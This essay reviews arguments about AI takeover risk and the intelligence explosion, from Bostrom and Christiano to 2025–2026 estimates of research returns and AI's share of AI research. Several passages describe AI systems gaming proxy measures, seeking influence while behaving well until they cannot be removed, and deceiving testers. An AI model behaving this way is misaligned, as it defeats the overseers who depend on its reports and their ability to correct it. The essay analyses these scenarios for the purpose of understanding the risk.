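In one scenario, people train AI systems on what they can measure. Burden and colleagues give the example of a law enforcement AI that developers train to reduce reported crimes, although people want less crime. The system might do well on its measure by discouraging people from reporting crimes. Similar systems run companies and factories, and all of them look successful by their own measures. Competition makes it hard for anyone to stop using them, and people's wishes gradually have less effect on what happens. People may survive in this scenario, and there is no single moment at which they lose control.

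In the other story, training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence. These systems behave well at first because developers shut down the ones that don't. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes a few of them fail. Each failure makes others more likely, and people discover they can't get rid of the systems that remain. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it involves many systems, and people lose control before an intelligence explosion.

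In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared such AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated the world's work. By then, he said, AIs that didn't want people to reverse the change would be doing nearly everything in the world, and together they could stop people from reversing it.

The stories show how a disaster could happen, but not how likely it is. People often notice a bad measure and replace it, as they might if official crime figures fell while burglaries in their street did not. For the first story to end badly, AI systems have to become so good at producing pleasing results that people stop noticing the problem, or so useful that people notice it and keep using them anyway. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that removing almost any single factor he described would still leave some risk. That is a much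 weaker claim than Yudkowsky's view that extinction is the expected result.

### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be an agent. In a 2019 report for Bostrom's institute, he argued that it would first take the form of many separate services. Each service would perform a limited task with limited resources, and people could combine them to achieve superhuman results across a wide range of work. Drexler also thought this would be a safer way to build AI.

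He accepted that AI could speed up AI research. Everitt and colleagues describe his view that AI tools could do more and more of the development until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, although no part of it was an agent. Good's feedback loop would then operate without any machine having a reason to take over the world. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires both an explosion and a system that pursues goals.

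Drexler's proposal is more convincing as advice than as a forecast. The main objection to it is that people might prefer agents. Burden and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into separate parts. They add that deep learning has generally worked better when one system learns a whole task. If so, a company that built a general agent would outcompete one that combined narrow services. The same commercial pressure later led companies to turn chatbots into agents. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a collection of specialised tools might behave like an agent, even if no single tool did.

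### Old conclusions with new premises

In a 2019 essay, *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski described how the case for concern had changed. He found that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments had relied heavily on a sudden jump in ability that would give one AI a decisive advantage. Many people had since dropped that assumption, but nobody had worked out the newer arguments in nearly as much detail. Christiano's two stories, for example, take about ten minutes to read, while Bostrom had written a book.

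Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, expressed a similar view in talks and interviews from 2018 onwards. He thought the early arguments were much less convincing if AI improved gradually, because people would probably see mild versions of a problem before they faced a fatal one.

Garfinkel also criticised inferring what real AI systems will do from what most possible ones would do. Burden and colleagues describe his comparison with an aeroplane that has 100 windows that could open. There would be about 10³⁰ combinations of open and closed windows, and only one would have them all closed, yet designers reliably choose that one because they have strong reasons to. Similarly, even if most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, the goals that developers choose might not.

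Garfinkel added that understanding what people want is part of being capable, so developers are unlikely to build a highly capable system that doesn't understand what they meant. Bostrom could reply that an AI might understand people's wishes perfectly and still not act on them. Garfinkel's point is stronger against the claim that an AI would misread a simple instruction than against the claim that it would deceive the person who gave it.

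When people drop an argument's main premise but keep its conclusion, outsiders may suspect them of looking for reasons to believe what they already believed. Those people may also have had good reasons all along that they never needed to write down. Setting out the newer argument and examining its steps is the way to find out.

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a case for concern about AI that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation. These systems don't have to improve themselves. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

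| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
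| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for each step multiply to about 5 per cent, which Burden and colleagues cite as the result of the most rigorous assessment available at the time. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The individual probabilities are guesses, but anyone who disagrees with the total can see which step to dispute.

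An intelligence explosion is not one of Carlsmith's premises, but it would affect the probability of the fifth, that people would permanently lose power once AI had begun to seek it. If an explosion made this 90 per cent likely, the overall probability would rise to about 12 per cent. If gradual progress let people regain control nine times out of ten, it would fall to about 1 per cent. Either figure would justify serious work on AI safety.

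### Taking the explosion out

The early argument combined claims about speed with claims about goals:

1. An AI that can do AI research improves itself from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or months.
2. No rival can keep up, so this AI, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it, and people don't know how to specify goals that leave out nothing important.
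4. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
5. An AI with bad goals may behave well until nobody can stop it.
6. So unless the designers get the AI's goals right the first time, people permanently lose control.

If the first premise is false, and AI takes twenty years to go from human level to superintelligence with many developers at a similar stage, the claim about misplaced goals still holds in full. A robot with the wrong objective would break the vase however slowly engineers had improved it. AI systems would also still have reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown.

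Concentration of power also remains a concern even if no one machine surpasses all the others, but for different reasons. A company could gain enormous power by owning most of the world's computing capacity, and a government could use AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders. In Christiano's stories, power passes to AI systems in general.

The claim that one project will decide everything is much weaker without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would probably leave several projects in competition.

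The claim that people get only one chance is also weaker without an explosion. Suppose engineers find and fix half of the remaining faults with each generation of AI. After ten generations, only about a thousandth of the original faults would be left. In an explosion, there might not be time for even one round of repairs.

A slow takeoff isn't necessarily safer overall, however, because it exposes people to danger for longer. Early believers pictured one very large risk, but a gradual takeoff could replace it with a long series of small ones. If each year carried a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be 39 per cent.

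People can be seriously concerned about AI without believing in an intelligence explosion, but without that belief they have less reason to accept the early community's plan for a small group to get the first superintelligence right. A gradual takeoff calls for more ordinary measures, such as testing, regulation and repairs, and for many more people to carry them out.

### The step that nobody can practise

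Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the most forceful reply to this hope. They argued that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. In their view, training rewards good behaviour but doesn't let engineers choose the goals the system ends up with. Developers can test their safety methods only on AI that is too weak to overpower humanity, and those methods must then work on AI that is strong enough to do so. They compared this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve if something fails in space.

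An AI could cross that line by improving itself, but also through ordinary training on more chips. The last step might be small by any measure of ability, but it matters to Yudkowsky and Soares because people can no longer recover from mistakes after it.

This is a problem for the calculation about repairs, which assumed that each generation reveals half of the remaining faults. If a fault appears only in a system strong enough to win, ten generations of weaker systems won't reveal it. Burden and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI's ability to deceive people might improve suddenly even while AI overall improves gradually. Tests that worked for years could then stop working without anyone realising.

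Yudkowsky didn't expect economic statistics to provide a warning either. In a discussion with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI killed everyone within seconds, which would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a method can pass every test and still fail in conditions that nobody could test. Their comparison with a space probe is less convincing, because a probe leaves the ground all at once, whereas people can give an AI more access and authority in stages. Whether an AI can overpower humanity also depends on people's defences at the time and on other AI systems that might help them. If those improve alongside the strongest AI, there may be no single step that separates safe tests from a fatal one.

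The disagreement is therefore about whether people can learn enough about stronger systems from weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require a change that makes experience with earlier systems a poor guide to later ones. An explosion would be an especially clear example, which may be why Yudkowsky relied on the idea for so long.

### What remains of the early picture

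The field's descriptions of itself have kept the focus on catastrophe but dropped the intelligence explosion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini collected descriptions of AI safety from papers, websites and organisations, and found many that limited the field to catastrophic risks from future systems or gave those risks priority. The descriptions they quote mention threats to human survival, loss of control and AI more intelligent than people, but none mentions an intelligence explosion.

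Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want the field to stop favouring catastrophic risks. They point out that language models can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, so it makes little sense to assign these problems to separate fields. They would like AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

They also observe that most technical work on AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers who justify this work by its benefits for future systems have to assume that those systems will be similar enough for the findings to apply. Belief in an explosion makes that assumption hard to accept, because the AI that matters could be many redesigns away from anything researchers have tested. People who expect gradual progress can rely more on the assumption, so they have a better reason to study the faults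 of current models.

Adopting a broader definition doesn't determine which dangers deserve the most money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic risks is not the best way to reduce harm, but they offer little evidence. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's estimate could adopt their definition and still spend most of a budget on preventing catastrophe.

The idea of an intelligence explosion is easier to find in academic journals. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two databases in September 2024. Some papers still described a sudden, unstoppable rise to superintelligence and others questioned it, but the review doesn't give the number on each side. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious, self-aware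 or autonomous, although neither Bostrom's argument nor Carlsmith's requires a conscious machine.

Bareis and colleagues concluded that these futures were too speculative for policymakers to prioritize. That conclusion is too broad for the evidence they reviewed, because they deliberately excluded blogs, books and other work that had not been peer reviewed. Christiano, Drexler and Carlsmith had used these kinds of publication to set out arguments that did not depend on a sudden jump.

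Their best criticism is that almost none of the papers discussed the money, chips, data centres and politics that AI development depends on. This counts heavily against the idea that a program could make itself superintelligent in a basement. It counts much less against Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems spread because companies and governments compete to use them. But anyone who predicts how quickly AI will improve, whether gradually or explosively, has to account for how many chips developers can buy and how many experiments they can run.

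## Whether AI that improves AI speeds up or slows down

I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected that once machines could do AI research, each improvement would bring the next one sooner. For decades nobody could test this, because no machine did such research. Nobody had estimates for Bostrom's formula or Yudkowsky's return curves either. Economists and forecasters began to make such estimates in the mid-2020s, concentrating on software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else that improves an AI without adding chips.

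### What r measures

Software efficiency doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI improves in some other equally useful way. Research effort is a running total, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people do. The number *r* is how many times efficiency doubles each time total effort doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. Then:

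1. To double efficiency, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last.
3. But after each doubling, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes about 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes about 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

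| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.1 months | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.4 days | 8 months |

Software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in every row, but progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1. Good took for granted that it was. If *r* is only slightly above 1, the speedup is much less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. At 1.2, ten doublings take about two-thirds as long as they would at a constant pace.

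This simple case assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research in a month. In practice, they would duplicate one another's work and compete for chips to run experiments on. Under the middle assumptions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), doubling the number of AI researchers would speed up research by only about 23 per cent. Each doubling would then take 0.97 times as long as the last if *r* were 1.2, and 1.09 times as long if it were 0.7. Progress would still speed up only if *r* were above 1, but its pace would change much more gradually.

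The simple case also lets software improve forever. Davidson and Houlden instead assumed a ceiling and lowered *r* by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reached zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

Finally, companies would keep adding hardware. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) calls the software loop the classic one, but AI could also help people design better chips and build more of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that total AI thinking was growing more than 500 times as fast as total human thinking. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal even if *r* were below 1, as long as companies kept buying chips.

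### Where the estimates come from

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the returns to software research might be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden put *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, then adjusted it for the case they were studying.

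| Consideration | r after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve AI after the main training run too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger hardware to make easy discoveries on | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

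Every adjustment involves some guesswork, and a small change to one can alter the conclusion. For example, Davidson and Houlden multiplied the starting estimate by 2, a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, *r* would have been about 1.0, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

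They then simulated what would happen if a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that thought 30 times as fast. They assumed that software progress would at first be about 8 times as fast as before, but thought anything from 2 to 32 times was possible. The simulations gave a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen within one year, and a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden didn't put much faith in these exact numbers and called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

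An explosion of this kind would be alarming, but it would take far longer than the days or weeks that Bostrom had considered plausible. It would also be slower than the one in the scenario *AI 2027*, which allowed about eight months for AI to go from superhuman at writing code to far better than the best human AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of something faster. In December 2025, a disclaimer on AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* said that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

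The estimates could also be too cautious. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors said that the figures for the ceiling came largely from asking people to guess how much software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. The author agreed that a reader could reasonably use a much wider range, and so think a very dramatic explosion more likely.

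Better data would help, but it is hard to get. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers. Their central estimates of *r* were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but all were very uncertain. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. Ho and Whitfill also tried growth in OpenAI's staff and computing budget, which implies an *r* of about 0.96 but misses research done outside the company.

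### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad supported his objection about diminishing returns by pointing to the falling productivity of research. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips had improved at a steady exponential rate only because companies kept adding researchers.

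Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but *r* already reflects this, and it can be above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find. Over the roughly four decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, research effort on chips doubled about four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, which gives an *r* of roughly 5.

Chips didn't set off an explosion because people did the research, and better chips didn't create more people. This also partly answers Chollet's point that science improves its own tools without exploding. Improving those tools has always required human labour, which grows slowly, and an AI that could do all the research would remove that requirement. But chips are an unusually favourable case. According to Davidson and Houlden, returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so software could become more like those fields as it matures.

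### Whether AI would run out of chips

A million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and experiments use a lot of computing power. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers and chips start out equally important, and a company multiplies its researchers by 100 without buying more chips. Its effective research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and 10-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, but adding even more researchers would never fully double it.

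In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace researchers, from how AI companies responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, so if companies can easily use chips in place of people, they should have bought much more computing power per employee. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. On that estimate, a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

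Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result when they assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computing power got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

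The second estimate depends heavily on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that each company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They had no data on research computing, so they based the ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warned that the result could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data but ignores the possibility that larger models need larger experiments. Whether AI that improves AI speeds up or slows down therefore depends on how well researchers can predict from small experiments what will work in large models.

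Ho and Whitfill also considered the intermediate case, in which σ is 1. They guessed that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing power, so *r* should be only a third as large when the number of chips is fixed. This puts all their estimates of *r* below 1. Davidson and Houlden had made a much smaller cut for the same reason, from 4 to 3, and this difference matters more than almost any other disagreement about the numbers. If they had cut *r* to a third at that step and kept their other adjustments, they would have ended up with about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

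Experiments could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill suggested giving researchers computing budgets chosen at random to see how much less those with small budgets discover. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford the largest runs.

### How long each round takes

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) focuses on what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to complete one feedback loop. An AI might take seconds to redesign the tools and instructions around it, but developing a better way to train the next model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. Very fast loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower loops make progress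 too.

As AI takes over from people, the generation time should fall and progress should speed up. Ord thinks that once the generation time reached its minimum, progress might continue at a fast but steady exponential rate until it approached a ceiling. That could still be alarming, because if each generation took a month and doubled the AI's ability, its ability would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord also points out that doing research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the pace never rose again.

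Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't show whether a runaway process has begun, which is a problem for forecasters. If some measure of ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but the increases could still level off later. Slow growth now could also be followed by very fast growth. Ord still treats an accelerating trend as some evidence for an explosion, and he suggests that companies might have to report their generation times.

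### What AI has done in AI research so far

In 2025, AI's contributions to improving AI were modest. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improved algorithms and reduced the time needed to train a language model by 1 per cent. It would take 69 such reductions to halve the training time.

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that, sixty years after Good's paper, no AI had kept improving itself without people. He wrote that human researchers had devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two. He was right that nothing like Good's explosion had happened, but Good predicted one only after machines surpassed people at designing machines, so its absence before then is weak evidence against his prediction.

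El Louadi also cited a fall in yearly gains on a general-knowledge test, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose. This is a poor measure of diminishing returns, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

By 2026 AI was doing much more AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings and has an interest in showing how capable its product is, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

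Anthropic's September system card, a safety report published with a new model, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether agents could take a research question all the way to a result. The questions in its two cases came from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have learned the answers from the published papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model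 had much the same outcome.

Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and the original authors might have been hard to please. But the results fit what many researchers had said in the 2025 interviews, that having good ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out. If so, AI could soon do most of a laboratory's work, measured in hours, while people still determined how quickly the laboratory made important discoveries.

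Cunningham and co-authors (September 2026) judged that the feedback from AI into AI research was still too weak to sustain itself, but was growing. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor, *k* was below 1 and rising. An observer would expect to see this shortly before an explosion, but also if the feedback later levelled off with *k* still below 1, because the remaining human work was too hard to automate or the experiments took too long.

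Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a warning the same month. The measurements are good reason to take the warning seriously, but they don't show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

### How this compares with the early predictions

The early believers correctly predicted that machines would help design better machines, when many researchers thought the subject was not worth discussing. Solomonoff's version, in which the same money buys more artificial researchers of ordinary ability as computing gets cheaper, has held up particularly well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that recent economic models use the same step. Those models therefore describe an explosion in the amount of research labour, and leave open how much would change if the researchers also became more intelligent.

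So far, the process of AI improving AI looks very different from Yudkowsky's picture of a program that rewrites its own code until it no longer needs anyone. Several companies use thousands of people, enormous data centres and help from older models to train new ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. A large part of the progress therefore came from buying hardware, which a program could not do just by rewriting its own code.

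People have watched AI's contribution to AI research grow over several years, rather than jump from useless to decisive within days, and companies publish figures on it. This is evidence against the expectation that the approach to self-improvement would be sudden and nearly invisible, and it supports Hanson's view that many developers would add many small improvements. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because the physicists in Yudkowsky's reactor example also had weeks of steady measurements before *k* passed 1.

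Nobody has yet tested the founders' central prediction, which is about an AI that can do all the research without people. The share of work that AI leads is weak evidence for it, because that share can rise to nearly 100 per cent while the few remaining tasks still limit progress. Stronger evidence would be a shorter time between generations of AI, together with a pace of discovery that kept rising when a company's supply of chips did not.
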